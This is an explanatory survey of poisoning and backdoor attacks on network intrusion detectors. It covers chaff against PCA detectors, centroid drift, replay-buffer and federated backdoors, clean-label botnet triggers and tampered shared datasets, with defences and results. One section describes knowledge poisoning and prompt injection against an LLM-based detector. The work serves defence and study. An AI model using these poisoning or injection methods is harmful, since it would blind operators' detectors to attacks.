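The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold computed from the residuals in the training week.

An invented network has two links, and its detector has learned one direction. The links carry (40, 40) in quiet hours and (52, 49) in busy hours, with equal numbers of each. The average is (46, 44.5) and the traffic varies along the direction (0.8, 0.6), so both kinds of hour have a residual of zero. A flood in a busy hour adds 10 to the second link, making the traffic (52, 59). This differs from the average by (6, 14.5), of which (10.8, 8.1) lies along the learned direction. The residual is therefore (−4.8, 6.4), with a length of 8. If the threshold corresponds to a length of 5, the detector raises an alarm.

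### Junk traffic before the flood

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so an attacker can turn a learned direction by adding variation along the route they plan to attack. Suppose the attacker sends 7 units of junk traffic, which the researchers call chaff, over the second link in every busy hour of the training week. Traffic in a busy hour is now (52, 56), the average moves to (46, 48), and the learned direction turns to (0.6, 0.8). The following week, the attacker stops sending chaff and launches the flood.

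| Measurement | Traffic on the two links | Residual after clean training | Residual after poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hour | (40, 40) | 0 | 0 |
| Busy hour | (52, 49) | 0 | 4.2 |
| Busy hour with flood | (52, 59) | 8 | 1.8 |

The detector misses the flood because the flood's residual is now smaller than that of an ordinary busy hour. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the flood would also set off an alarm in every busy hour.

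Rubinstein and colleagues assume that the attacker controls computers, or a router, at the node where the flood will enter the network. The attacker can add traffic but can't delay or drop anybody else's, and can't falsify the measurements. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the chaff:

- An attacker who knows nothing about the traffic sends a fixed amount at random moments.
- An attacker who can see the traffic *y* on the entry link sends chaff only when *y* is above its average α. The amount is (*y* − α)<sup>θ</sup>, where θ sets the strength of the attack.
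- An attacker who knows the past and future traffic on every link, and can add chaff anywhere, solves an optimisation problem. Nobody has such powers, but this case gives an idea of the most that chaff could achieve.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the all-knowing attacker's best strategy is to put all the chaff on the links of the route they intend to flood, even though the busiest routes have the most influence on the learned directions. An attacker at a single node can therefore use much the same strategy.

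The researchers trained the detector on one week of traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next week's. They poisoned the training week for one route at a time, and simulated a flood along that route in each of the test week's 2,016 five-minute windows. Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the route's links by 10%, it missed 28% if the attacker could see only the entry link, and 38% if the attacker knew everything. With 30% more traffic, it missed about 90% of the floods if the attacker knew everything, although an increase of that size might itself draw attention.

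These percentages measure the volume of added traffic, not the share of training data the attacker alters. The attacker who watches the entry link alters every measurement taken when that link is busier than average, so nearly half of the training data could be poisoned.

Rubinstein and colleagues point out that an attacker with a 28% chance of success can try again in another window, but every failed attempt raises an alarm, and somebody may respond to it. The damage to the detector as a whole is perhaps more serious. With 20% more traffic, the detector was on average little better than random guessing at telling floods from normal traffic, whatever threshold the operator chose.

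The test somewhat favored the detector, because the team picked the two weeks in which the unpoisoned version had missed the fewest floods. Even then, the detector was weak on some routes. Traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles, for example, lay almost along the learned directions, so a flood there added little to the residual, and an attacker on that route needed hardly any poison.

### Growing the chaff week by week

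A sudden 10% rise in traffic is risky for the attacker because the detector discards flagged measurements before retraining. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore tried a slower attack, named Boiling Frog after the folk tale about a frog in gradually heated water. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The detector accepts most of it and retrains on it, which makes the detector more tolerant of the next, larger amount.

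When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70% after the same time. To make it miss 50% after a single week, the attacker had to add about 18% more traffic. The detector rejected around 5% of the chaff, the traffic the attacker added, at growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. It rejected more at 15% in the early weeks, but after a month it had trained on enough chaff to let most of the rest through.

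The team tested the slow attack on artificial traffic. They had wanted to use the real six months, but Abilene's traffic changed so much that the detector didn't work consistently from week to week even without an attacker. They argue that steady artificial traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so a failure there is telling. That is fair, but steady traffic may also be easier for the attacker, who doesn't have to keep the chaff growing on top of random swings. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, had separately found that the method was difficult to tune on a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, another backbone.

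### Medians in place of variances

The attack works because variance squares every deviation, so a few large values can outweigh many small ones. The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, instead finds the directions with the largest median absolute deviation. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 97, and the median of those distances is 1. Changing the 100 to 1,000 leaves the result at 1, while the variance grows about a hundredfold.

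ANTIDOTE replaces averages with medians in two other places. It measures deviations from the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements, a multidimensional version of the median. It sets the alarm threshold from the median and the median absolute deviation of the residuals, and assumes that large residuals are more common than a normal distribution would predict. No quick formula gives the new directions, so a program tries many angles and keeps the best.

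In one example with heavy poisoning, the direction that the original detector learned from variances shifted far towards the attacked route, while ANTIDOTE's shifted only slightly. Chaff that added 10% to the traffic made the original detector much worse at separating floods from normal traffic, but according to Nelson it affected ANTIDOTE only slightly. ANTIDOTE resisted the poisoning on nearly all the routes, and the two detectors performed about equally well on clean data.

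An attacker must control half of the measurements to make a median absolute deviation arbitrarily wrong, and no measure of spread does better. Traffic is above its average for perhaps half of the week, so an attacker who adds chaff at all those times is close to that threshold. An attacker below it can still shift the estimate by a bounded amount. ANTIDOTE makes poisoning much harder but does not provably prevent it.

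### How far an attacker can drag a centre

The backbone experiments give success rates for one network. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how much poisoned data an attacker needs against a detector simple enough to allow the calculation. The detector's centre is the average of *n* training points, like a face template that averages accepted pictures. If a new point is within a distance *r* of the centre, the detector adds it to the average. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

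Suppose that an attack lies at a distance of 3*r* from the centre. The detector will accept it once the centre has moved 2*r* towards it. As with the template, the attacker always sends the point closest to the attack that the detector will still accept. If the detector never forgets, the first such point moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1), the second by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* points the total is

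$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+i}\right)\le r\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side to 2*r* gives *i* = *n*(e² − 1), or about 6.4*n* points. The number of points grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had found this in 2006, and it seemed to favor defenders.

A detector that never forgets can hardly adapt to new traffic, however. If it drops an old point whenever a new one arrives, every poisoned point moves the centre by the full *r*/*n*, and a shift of 2*r* takes only 2*n* points. For a detector that starts from 1,000 points, the formulas give:

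| Shift of the centre | Poisoned points if the detector keeps everything | Poisoned points if it keeps the latest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1*r* | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2*r* | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3*r* | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5*r* | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The choice of which old point to drop does little to slow the attack. Dropping the oldest or a random one gives the same result on average. When the point most similar to the new one was dropped in simulations, the centre still moved steadily, and it moved faster than under the other rules when each point consisted of 100 numbers. Kloft and Laskov had expected this rule to slow the attack because it keeps the remaining data varied.

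All of this assumes that nobody except the attacker sends anything. Honest traffic pulls the centre back, and the pull grows as the centre moves away. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the points, each new point moves the centre by an average of

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(\nu r-(1-\nu)D\big),$$

where *D* is the distance it has already moved. The movement stops when the two terms are equal, at *D* = *r*ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can shift the centre by about 0.05*r* on average and no further, even after years of trying. One who sends 20% gets 0.25*r*. To reach 2*r*, the attacker has to supply two thirds of everything the detector learns from.

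This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one, but it depends on the detector continuing to accept honest traffic. Once the centre has moved far enough for the detector to reject some honest points, those points no longer pull it back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a set fraction α of honest traffic, the operator restores an earlier, clean version. The average shift then stays below

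$$r\,\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)},$$

which for 5% attacker traffic and a 1% limit on false alarms is about 0.063*r*, hardly more than before. The operator needs some way to tell a false alarm from a real one, and must have kept a clean version.

The formulas probably overestimate the attacker in one respect, because an attacker has to send an actual request and there may be none that matches the ideal point. Kloft and Laskov tested the method on ten days of web requests to a German research institute and on real exploits, representing each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. They report that their limits were nonetheless close to what they measured. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* gives comparable estimates of the smallest number of poisoned points for three other common kinds of anomaly detector.

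The risk depends heavily on ν, the attacker's share of the traffic, which varies between networks. On a busy backbone link, one customer's traffic is a small share of the total, but one person with a script could easily send most of the requests to a web server that gets a few hundred a night. An operator could limit how many training points come from any one source, although an attacker with many hijacked computers would get around that.

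### The stored examples of a detector that keeps learning

Newer detectors are often neural networks that sort traffic into named attacks, and they have a different problem with forgetting. When an operator trains such a network on a new kind of attack, it tends to stop recognizing the old ones. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, measured this on 1.1 million flow records from the public dataset CICIDS2017. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in four rounds with two classes of traffic each. Benign traffic appeared only in the first round. After the fourth round, the network classified 0.52% of the test records correctly.

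The usual fix is a replay buffer, a store of old examples that the program mixes into every later round of training. With a buffer, the accuracy was 99.95%. But the buffer also gives an attacker lasting influence over training, because a record corrupted once goes back into the training data every round. Ariffin and colleagues studied an attacker who can edit the stored records but not the network.

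In their first attack, they gave every stored record a random wrong label. Accuracy dropped to 0.53%, a failure an operator would notice at once. This happened even when the buffer held only 1% of each class's training records. The 1% is the size of the buffer, not the poison rate, since all of its labels were false. By the last round, the buffer would have held about 6,800 falsely labelled records, compared with 3,545 new records. Accuracy was almost the same as with no buffer at all. The two classes from the last round make up 0.52% of the test data, so the network had probably learned those and got nearly everything else wrong.

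In the second attack, a backdoor, the researchers wrote a fixed pattern into the packet timings of some stored records and labelled those records benign, so that the network would learn to pass any attack with that pattern. They estimated the attack success rate for three buffer sizes after each of the three rounds that used a buffer.

| Buffer size, share of each class | Accuracy on ordinary traffic | Attack success after rounds 2, 3 and 4 |
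|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.92% | invalid, 100%, invalid |
| 5% | 99.82% | 100%, 95.1%, invalid |
| 10% | 97.76% | 96.4%, 95.6%, 100% |

The three invalid success rates were impossibly high, at between 150% and 220%. Ariffin and colleagues calculated the rates indirectly. They took the number of attack records that the poisoned network classified as benign, subtracted the number that a clean network misclassified, and divided by the number of records they had given the trigger. In one case, only 20 records had the trigger, so chance differences between the two networks dominated the result. In the other two, triggers from an earlier round were still in the test data.

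The six usable results are still good evidence that the backdoor worked. They are least complete for the smallest buffer, where the backdoor was best hidden. With the largest buffer, all three results are valid, but accuracy fell by two percentage points, which a careful operator might notice. The macro-averaged F1, which gives rare attacks the same weight as benign traffic, fell from 0.996 to 0.893, so an operator who checked each class separately would have had a clearer warning.

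Both attacks require access to the stored records or to the system that labels them, so an outsider who can only send packets couldn't have carried them out. The team edited the numbers in the records directly, though pacing packets to produce the trigger on a real network should be easy, as it is for the timing triggers that other researchers have hidden in fixed datasets. They tested no defences, but they recommend protecting the buffer from changes, auditing its contents and rechecking its labels.

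### Detectors that households train together

Federated learning spreads training over many places. In a detector for household devices such as cameras and smart plugs, a gateway in each home trains a copy of the model on local traffic. It sends only the resulting weights to a central server, which averages the copies and sends the result back to every gateway. Keeping the traffic at home helps privacy, but it also means that whoever runs the server cannot check the training data.

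*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by infecting some of the devices behind the gateways, without breaking into the gateways themselves. An infected camera sends small amounts of malicious traffic while its gateway is learning what is normal. The gateway works correctly but passes on poisoned weights, and averaging can spread the backdoor to homes where every device is clean. In tests on three datasets with traffic from 46 devices, the attack planted backdoors and evaded the defences of the time. Many of those defences looked for gateways whose weights differed sharply from the rest, and using only small amounts of malicious traffic keeps that difference small.

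Some of the same researchers later proposed *FLAME* (2022). In this defence, the server groups similar sets of weights, discards the outliers, limits how far any remaining set can shift the average, and then adds enough random noise to drown out what is left of a backdoor. They report that this removed backdoors from several kinds of model, including detectors for household devices, with little loss of accuracy. Like the cap on an attacker's share of the traffic, FLAME relies on most participants being honest.

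### Poisoning what a detector looks up

Some experimental detectors look up past traffic instead of learning from it. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues built one around a language model in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026). A program turns each new flow record into a short text and searches a database for the most similar past records, which carry labels such as "benign" or "exploits". The language model then uses these records to classify the new flow.

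To poison this system, an attacker copies records of real attacks into the database with the label "benign". When a similar attack arrives, the search ranks those records near the top, and the language model receives them as evidence that the traffic is harmless. This isn't strictly data poisoning, because the model's weights don't change. The false records take effect with the next search, while poisoned training data takes effect only after the next retraining. They are also easier to remove, since deleting them ends the attack, whereas a network that has learned from bad data has to be retrained on cleaned data.

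The defence works because a false label doesn't change the traffic a record describes. For each label, the program computes the average embedding of the clean records. A record falsely labelled "benign" lies closer to the average of some attack class than to the benign average, so the program moves it down the search results. On a recovery scale where 1.0 is the undefended system's performance on clean data, the defended system scored 1.0 when 1% of the records had false labels (20 in a database of 2,000) and 0.57 when 30% did.

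The attacker can also hide instructions to the language model in a record, known as prompt injection. This changed the answer in 35% to 55% of cases when the model read a single record, but in only 0.6% to 2.4% when it read several.

Probably nobody would rely on this detector yet. In a comparison on 499 flows without poison, its macro-averaged F1 was 0.27, against 0.68 for an ordinary decision-tree classifier. Apurba and colleagues suggest using it alongside a faster classifier, mainly to explain alarms. Even in that role, a poisoned database could lead an analyst to dismiss a correct alarm from the classifier.

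## Hiding botnet traffic by adding ordinary-looking connections

Most of the detectors in the previous section learned what normal traffic looks like. A supervised classifier also learns from labels, but Severi and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison one just by adding connections. Their attacker controls one or a few computers on the monitored network and wants the traffic of a botnet, a group of infected machines that take orders from a remote operator, to pass as harmless. The attacker can't change any labels or alter or delete anybody's traffic, and can only make more connections and wait for the network's owner to train on them.

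The attack is a clean-label backdoor whose trigger is a short series of connections. While the classifier's owner collects training data, the attacker's computer makes these connections among its ordinary ones. Later, an infected machine makes the same connections alongside its malicious ones, and the classifier should label the combined traffic benign. With evasion, the attacker would not have to wait for the classifier to be trained, but would have to work out a new disguise for each piece of traffic instead of reusing one trigger.

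### Why the attacker can't just choose the numbers

An attacker who poisons a photograph directly edits the pixels that the facial recognition model takes as input. A flow classifier takes only totals, minimums, maximums and counts for each 30-second window of a computer's connections, and the attacker can influence these numbers only by sending traffic.

One added connection changes many of the numbers the classifier uses, including the count for its protocol, the count for its final state and the totals for packets, bytes and duration. It can never lower a total or raise a minimum. The fields also depend on one another. A connection can't carry 5,000 bytes in zero packets, and traffic to a given port usually uses a particular protocol. There may therefore be no traffic that produces the values most likely to fool the classifier. Attackers who can edit stored records, like those in *Analyzing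 and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), don't have this problem.

### From influential features to real connections

Severi and colleagues start with the numbers and work back to traffic in five steps:

1. The attacker ranks the features by their influence on the classifier's decisions and keeps the top eight.
2. For each of the eight, the attacker picks a high value from botnet traffic, the 95th percentile, which only 5% of botnet windows exceed.
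3. The attacker searches their own records for the real botnet window that comes closest to these eight values.
4. In the connection log, the attacker finds the run of consecutive connections that gave that window its values. This run is the trigger.
5. A computer under the attacker's control makes these connections, in the same order, during otherwise benign activity.

The disguise uses feature values taken from botnet traffic. The classifier relies heavily on these features to recognise a botnet, so examples with the same values labelled "benign" strongly affect what it learns. High values also suit an attacker who can only add connections.

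For the first step, the researchers tried two kinds of ranking. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to a model's decisions, but it needs many queries to the victim's classifier. The other method trains a simple decision tree on the attacker's own data to find which features best separate the two classes. It needs no access to the classifier, and one version, which measures the separation by entropy, gave the highest average success rate on the main dataset.

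As an invented example, suppose the two features are the number of connections in a window and the kilobytes sent, and their 95th percentiles for botnet traffic are 9 connections and 5.0 kilobytes. The attacker has records of three botnet windows, (8, 4.6), (12, 3.0) and (3, 5.2). Their distances from (9, 5.0) are about 1.1, 3.6 and 6.0, so the attacker chooses the first. In the log, this window has eight connections, seven that sent 0.5 kilobytes each and one that sent 1.1. The attacker's computer then makes the same eight connections during a window in which it has made two ordinary ones.

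| Window | Connections | Kilobytes sent | Label in training, or result the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 2 | 2.0 | Benign |
| Ordinary traffic with the trigger | 10 | 6.6 | Benign |
| Botnet traffic | 5 | 3.1 | Malicious |
| Botnet traffic with the trigger, after training | 13 | 7.7 | Benign |

A decision tree could fit the first three rows with the rule that a window with at least 8 connections and at least 4.6 kilobytes is benign. Every window that contains the trigger satisfies this rule, because other connections can only increase the two totals. The classifier would also label as benign the few botnet windows that reach both values without the trigger, slightly reducing its accuracy. Real classifiers use many more features and more complicated rules, but the attack relies on the same kind of association.

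### Seventy per cent success from one window in a thousand

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on three public datasets. The main one, the Neris scenario of CTU-13, contains about nine million connections from a university network with a botnet on it. They trained on two of its three recording periods, tested on 85% of the third, and gave the attacker the remaining 15%. CIC-IDS 2018 contains traffic from machines infected with the malware Zeus and Ares. ISCX 2016 contains only traffic from ordinary applications, and there the attacker wanted to disguise video, which an employer might ban, as file transfers or chat.

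Only a small share of the CTU-13 traffic is malicious, so a classifier could score well on accuracy by calling everything benign. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of malicious windows that the classifier catches:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On CTU-13, gradient boosting had a precision of 0.996 and a recall of 0.925, which gives 0.959. The F1 scores without poison were:

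| Dataset | Task | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | Detect the Neris botnet | 0.959 | 0.927 |
| CIC-IDS 2018 | Detect botnet traffic | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| ISCX 2016 | Tell video from file transfer | 0.800 | 0.719 |
| ISCX 2016 | Tell video from chat | 0.901 | 0.919 |

To measure the attack on CTU-13, the researchers added the trigger to 200 test windows and counted how many the poisoned classifier called benign. They left out windows that a clean classifier already misclassified. Against gradient boosting, the attack succeeded up to 70% of the time when the attacker had poisoned 0.1% of the training windows, and 95% of the time at 1%. F1 fell by less than 0.037 on average. If gradient boosting's F1 fell by that much solely because it missed more botnet windows, its recall would drop from 92.5% to about 86%, and an owner with a trustworthy test set could notice.

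The 70% figure is for the best method of choosing features. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, reran the attack and averaged the results for entropy and SHAP. Against gradient boosting, the average was 51% at a poison rate of 0.1%. It rose to 86% at 0.5% and 88% at 1%, then fell to 80% at 5%, so the attacker gains little by poisoning more than 0.5% of windows.

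Results also varied a lot between runs, which tended to go either well or badly, with few near the average. Larger triggers generally worked better, and a trigger's size depends on which real botnet window lies closest to the chosen values. An attack with an average success rate of 70% may therefore produce a trigger that works almost every time or one that mostly fails, and the attacker would have to use it to find out which. Choosing the eight features at random also produced a good trigger occasionally, but was much less reliable.

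The neural network was harder to poison than the gradient boosting model, but the attack still had some success at poison rates between 0.1% and 0.5%. Severi and colleagues report that the attack also worked on the other two datasets, and on classifiers that use features computed by an autoencoder instead of totals and counts.

The poison rate is the share of training windows that are poisoned, and a computer produces only one window per destination port every 30 seconds. If the training set held a million windows, poisoning 0.1% of them from one computer through one port would take at least 8 hours and 20 minutes. An attacker who controlled an office laptop for a week would have more than enough time.

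### Making the trigger blend in

A laptop that repeats a piece of botnet traffic hundreds of times might attract attention. The attacker's simplest remedy is to shorten this trigger by dropping connections that don't affect the chosen features, such as those to other ports, and searching for the shortest consecutive run that still gives those features the right values. The shortened trigger worked less well on average than the full one, and the poisoned windows can still look unusual.

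The second method keeps the fields that matter and makes up the rest. If the important features concern TCP connections to port 80, the program keeps TCP and port 80 and fills in the other fields one at a time, using a Bayesian network, a diagram of which fields depend on which. It picks an application protocol in proportion to how often each appears on port 80 in the attacker's data, then a connection state that is common for that protocol. It then chooses a packet count from the usual range and a byte count that fits the packet count. The result looks like ordinary traffic, except in the features that carry the backdoor.

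When Severi and colleagues compared the generated connections with clean traffic, the distributions were close. They also tried an Isolation Forest, a program that looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest, and it was ineffective at finding the poison. The disguise makes the attack weaker, however. These are the success rates against gradient boosting from the 2024 experiments:

| Training windows poisoned | Full trigger | Generated trigger |
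|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 42% |
| 1% | 88% | 52% |
| 2% | 86% | 51% |
| 5% | 80% | 62% |

The generated trigger often fooled the neural network even when nobody had poisoned its training data. An attacker with such a trigger can evade detection without poisoning, so the trigger's success against the neural network is not good evidence that the backdoor worked. The 2024 team therefore left this case out of its tests.

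### Whether the owner would collect the poison and call it benign

The experiments used recorded traffic, so the researchers could add the poisoned windows to the training set and label them "benign" themselves. A real attacker depends on the network's owner to add the windows and give them that label.

Attackers also need data like the owner's to choose the features and find a trigger. In the experiment, the attacker's 15% came from the same network as the test data and contained the same botnet. Botnet operators can easily record their own malware, but labelled benign traffic from the target network is harder to get. A laptop inside the network can record its own connections, but these may not show what is normal for a mail server. Data from elsewhere may be a poor substitute because behaviour that is anomalous in one network can be normal in another, as *SoK: The Impact of Unlabelled Data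 in Cyberthreat Detection* (2022) points out. Giving the attacker a different network's traffic would have been a more demanding test.

The attacker must also know roughly which features the classifier uses. This is a smaller obstacle, because many detectors compute similar totals from the same few monitoring tools. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) describes partial knowledge of the features as realistic for an expert attacker.

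The paper is much more sceptical about poisoning. If the owner bought the detector from a vendor who trained it on its own data, traffic on the owner's network never reaches the training set. If the owner retrains the detector on local traffic, an infected machine has some indirect influence on the training set. But the paper calls poisoning it this way unfeasible unless the attacker can also read the training data, because otherwise they can't be sure that the owner used their connections.

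The point about vendors is convincing, but the demand for certainty is less so, because an attacker loses little by making a few thousand harmless connections that the owner never uses. Trying the trigger afterwards is riskier, since a failed attempt may raise an alarm and expose an infected machine. Retraining on recent traffic is also common for supervised classifiers, according to *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026).

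*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, and 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data. Only 4.7% described a system in which outsiders could reach both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, as a backdoor requires. These figures probably understate the risk for intrusion detection, because only about one respondent in seven worked for a cybersecurity company, and a sensor may already have recorded an attacker's traffic in the training set before the network owner restricts access to it. The survey also found that many research papers assume implausibly powerful attackers. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, far more than Severi and colleagues needed.

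The label is the weakest link in the attack. How the poisoned windows get the label "benign" depends on the owner's procedure:

- If the owner labels traffic by machine, and treats everything from computers with no known infection as benign, the attack should work until somebody discovers the attacker's computer.
- If an analyst investigates the computer, the result depends on what is on it. Connections that merely imitate a botnet's timing and volume may do no harm, and "benign" might even be the correct label.
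- If the owner's current detector supplies the labels, the full trigger is in trouble. It consists of botnet traffic with high values in exactly the features that identify a botnet, so the detector may well label the windows malicious and raise an alarm.

The generated trigger might do better in the third case, but it keeps the telltale features. The experiment included none of these procedures. The attacker's assumptions would hold fairly well for a company that labels its data by machine and retrains every month, but they wouldn't hold at all for one that uses a vendor's finished detector.

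Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, instead assume that the attacker contributes recordings from a single device to a public or third-party source of benign traffic. The victim trains on traffic from that source and on attack examples from a trustworthy one. The attacker adds bursts of packets to the device's benign traffic and later adds similar bursts to malicious traffic to hide it. With 2% of the training data poisoned, this worked 78% to 98% of the time for four kinds of attack on an industrial control system. It worked 92% to 98% of the time for three kinds of attack on household devices, but only 39% of the time for Mirai, a botnet that infects such devices.

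Chathoth and Lee think the Mirai attack worked poorly because the traffic came from many devices and each supplied few packets. Poisoning all the devices' traffic helped, and so did sending the packets in each burst closer together. Severi's attacker faces the same limit, since one laptop supplies little of a large network's traffic.

### Sorting the training data without a clean sample

Many defences against backdoors need a set of examples the defender knows are clean. Such a set may be easy to assemble for photographs, but an expert has to examine network traffic, and the traffic the expert samples may itself be poisoned. In their 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues tried one such defence, Selective Amnesia, on the neural network. It trains the classifier on random labels to erase what it has learned, then retrains it on clean data. With a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, the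 attack's success rate dropped from about 65% to 30%. With 1%, the defence failed to prevent the attack.

Their own defence uses what the attacker can't avoid. A clean-label attacker can poison only benign examples, so everything labelled malicious is safe to keep. The poisoned windows all contain the same trigger, so they resemble one another in the features that matter most. There are also few of them compared with the ordinary traffic. The defence has four stages:

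1. A decision tree ranks the 1,152 features, and the program keeps the four most useful.
2. A clustering program groups the benign windows that have similar values for these four.
3. The program assumes that the largest group, which usually contains at least half of the training set, is clean. It trains a classifier on this group and the malicious windows, and measures the classifier's error on every other group.
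4. It adds the groups with the lowest error, 5% of all groups at a time, and retrains after each addition. It stops when it has accepted 80% of them.

Poisoned groups should end up among the last 20%, because a classifier that hasn't learned the backdoor predicts the label "malicious" for their botnet-like values. The owner can discard the remaining groups, or patch them by replacing the values of their most important features with random values from the accepted windows. The table gives the results for gradient boosting and the full trigger, in percent.

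| Training windows poisoned | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, discarding | F1, discarding | Attack success, patching | F1, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.7 | 0.0 | 85.9 | 0.0 | 90.6 |
| 0.5 | 85.8 | 6.5 | 94.8 | 11.0 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 88.5 | 0.2 | 95.4 | 9.8 | 93.4 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 87.1 | 9.3 | 92.6 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 11.0 | 95.3 |

Discarding nearly eliminates the attack, but it also removes any harmless traffic in the last fifth of the groups. This is mostly unusual traffic, which a classifier needs to train on to avoid mistaking it for an attack. F1 was about 96% without poison and fell by ten points in the worst case. The losses don't follow the amount of poison, so they probably depend on which harmless groups came last. The false alarm rate ranged from 0.02% to 0.21%, or 200 to 2,100 per million benign windows. Patching keeps more of the data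 and gives steadier, though not always higher, F1 scores, but it lets about one attack in ten through.

Discarding lowered the neural network's F1 much more, to between 46% and 65%, compared with about 93% for a clean network. Between 11% and 32% of the poisoned windows still passed the filter. The paper's main text gives an F1 range of 86% to 97%, which fits only gradient boosting. An F1 of 46% is too low for a useful detector, so the defence is practical only for gradient boosting.

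The generated trigger also got past the filter more often. For gradient boosting, the filter accepted between 31% and 65% of its poisoned windows. Severi and colleagues argue that this matters less because the trigger is weaker. That is only partly reassuring, since the trigger worked about half the time at a poison rate of 1% with no defence.

Another version of the defense was meant to keep more harmless data by removing only groups whose error changed in a suspicious way, instead of a fixed fifth. F1 then stayed near 97%, but at poison rates of 0.5% or more, the full trigger still worked 30% to 53% of the time. An owner therefore has to choose between losing usable data and leaving part of the backdoor in place. For a classifier that takes little compute to retrain, such as gradient boosting, trying several settings and comparing the false alarms would be reasonable.

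All of these tests used attackers who didn't know about the defence. An attacker who knew about it could build the trigger from a mixture of influential and unimportant features, so that the poisoned windows no longer formed a tight group in the four features the program examines. Severi and colleagues expect this would make the backdoor less reliable but harder to find, though they did not measure either effect. Newer work doesn't measure them either. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), for example, looks for backdoors inside a trained intrusion detector, but considers only attackers who can falsify labels.

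## Altering a few records in a shared intrusion detection dataset

An attacker who tampers with a shared dataset can edit the finished records, whereas Severi and colleagues' attacker could only send traffic and hope that the network's owner would train on it. Labelled attack traffic is scarce, so many developers rely on public datasets. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could upload an altered copy of one to data-sharing sites such as Zenodo or Kaggle, imitate the original download page, or bribe the people who label the records.

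Users can detect even one changed record by comparing their file's hash with one from the original publisher. But several research groups have published repaired versions of the most popular datasets, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) names three for two collections. A repaired file won't match the original's hash, so its users need a hash from whoever repaired it.

### A backdoor from a few hundred records

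In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter and colleagues tested how few records an attacker has to alter. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which was also one of Severi's three datasets. According to FKIE-CAD's *cse cic ids2018*, it contains about five days of traffic from a simulated company with 450 computers, under attack from 50 other machines. A program called CICFlowMeter turned the packets into flow records with about 80 features each.

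Spelter and colleagues trained a neural network on 80% of the data. It had five hidden layers, with 512 neurons in the first and 32 in the last. In most tests, the trigger was a value in a single feature. They tried seven features, including connection duration, the total time between packets in one direction, and packets per second. They conclude that altering 0.001% of the training data is enough for an effective backdoor.

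Their own figures for brute-force attacks, which involve repeatedly guessing passwords, don't support that conclusion. The record counts below are estimates. *A Survey for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) lists 13,484,708 benign records in the dataset, 83.07% of the total, which gives about 16.2 million records overall and 13 million for training. Spelter and colleagues removed some invalid records first, so the true counts are probably lower.

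| Training records altered | Approximate number | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 28% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% |
| 0.005% | 650 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1,300 | 100% |
| 0.05% | 6,500 | 100% |

The claim is more accurate for the average of four kinds of attack, where the best triggers came close to 100% at the lowest rates. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because anyone who can alter 130 records in a file of 16 million can usually alter 650, and neither change shows up in ordinary accuracy.

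The result also weakens a possible explanation for why low poison rates fail. Le Roux and colleagues suspected that their face network forgot the backdoor between poisoned pictures, because only about one training batch in ten contained any. Spelter's batches held 512 records, so at a poison rate of 0.005% only about one in 40 contained a poisoned record, yet the backdoor worked every time. Forgetting may depend on how hard the trigger is to learn, and one unusual number in a table is presumably much easier to learn than a patch on a face.

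### Why timings worked better than packet rates

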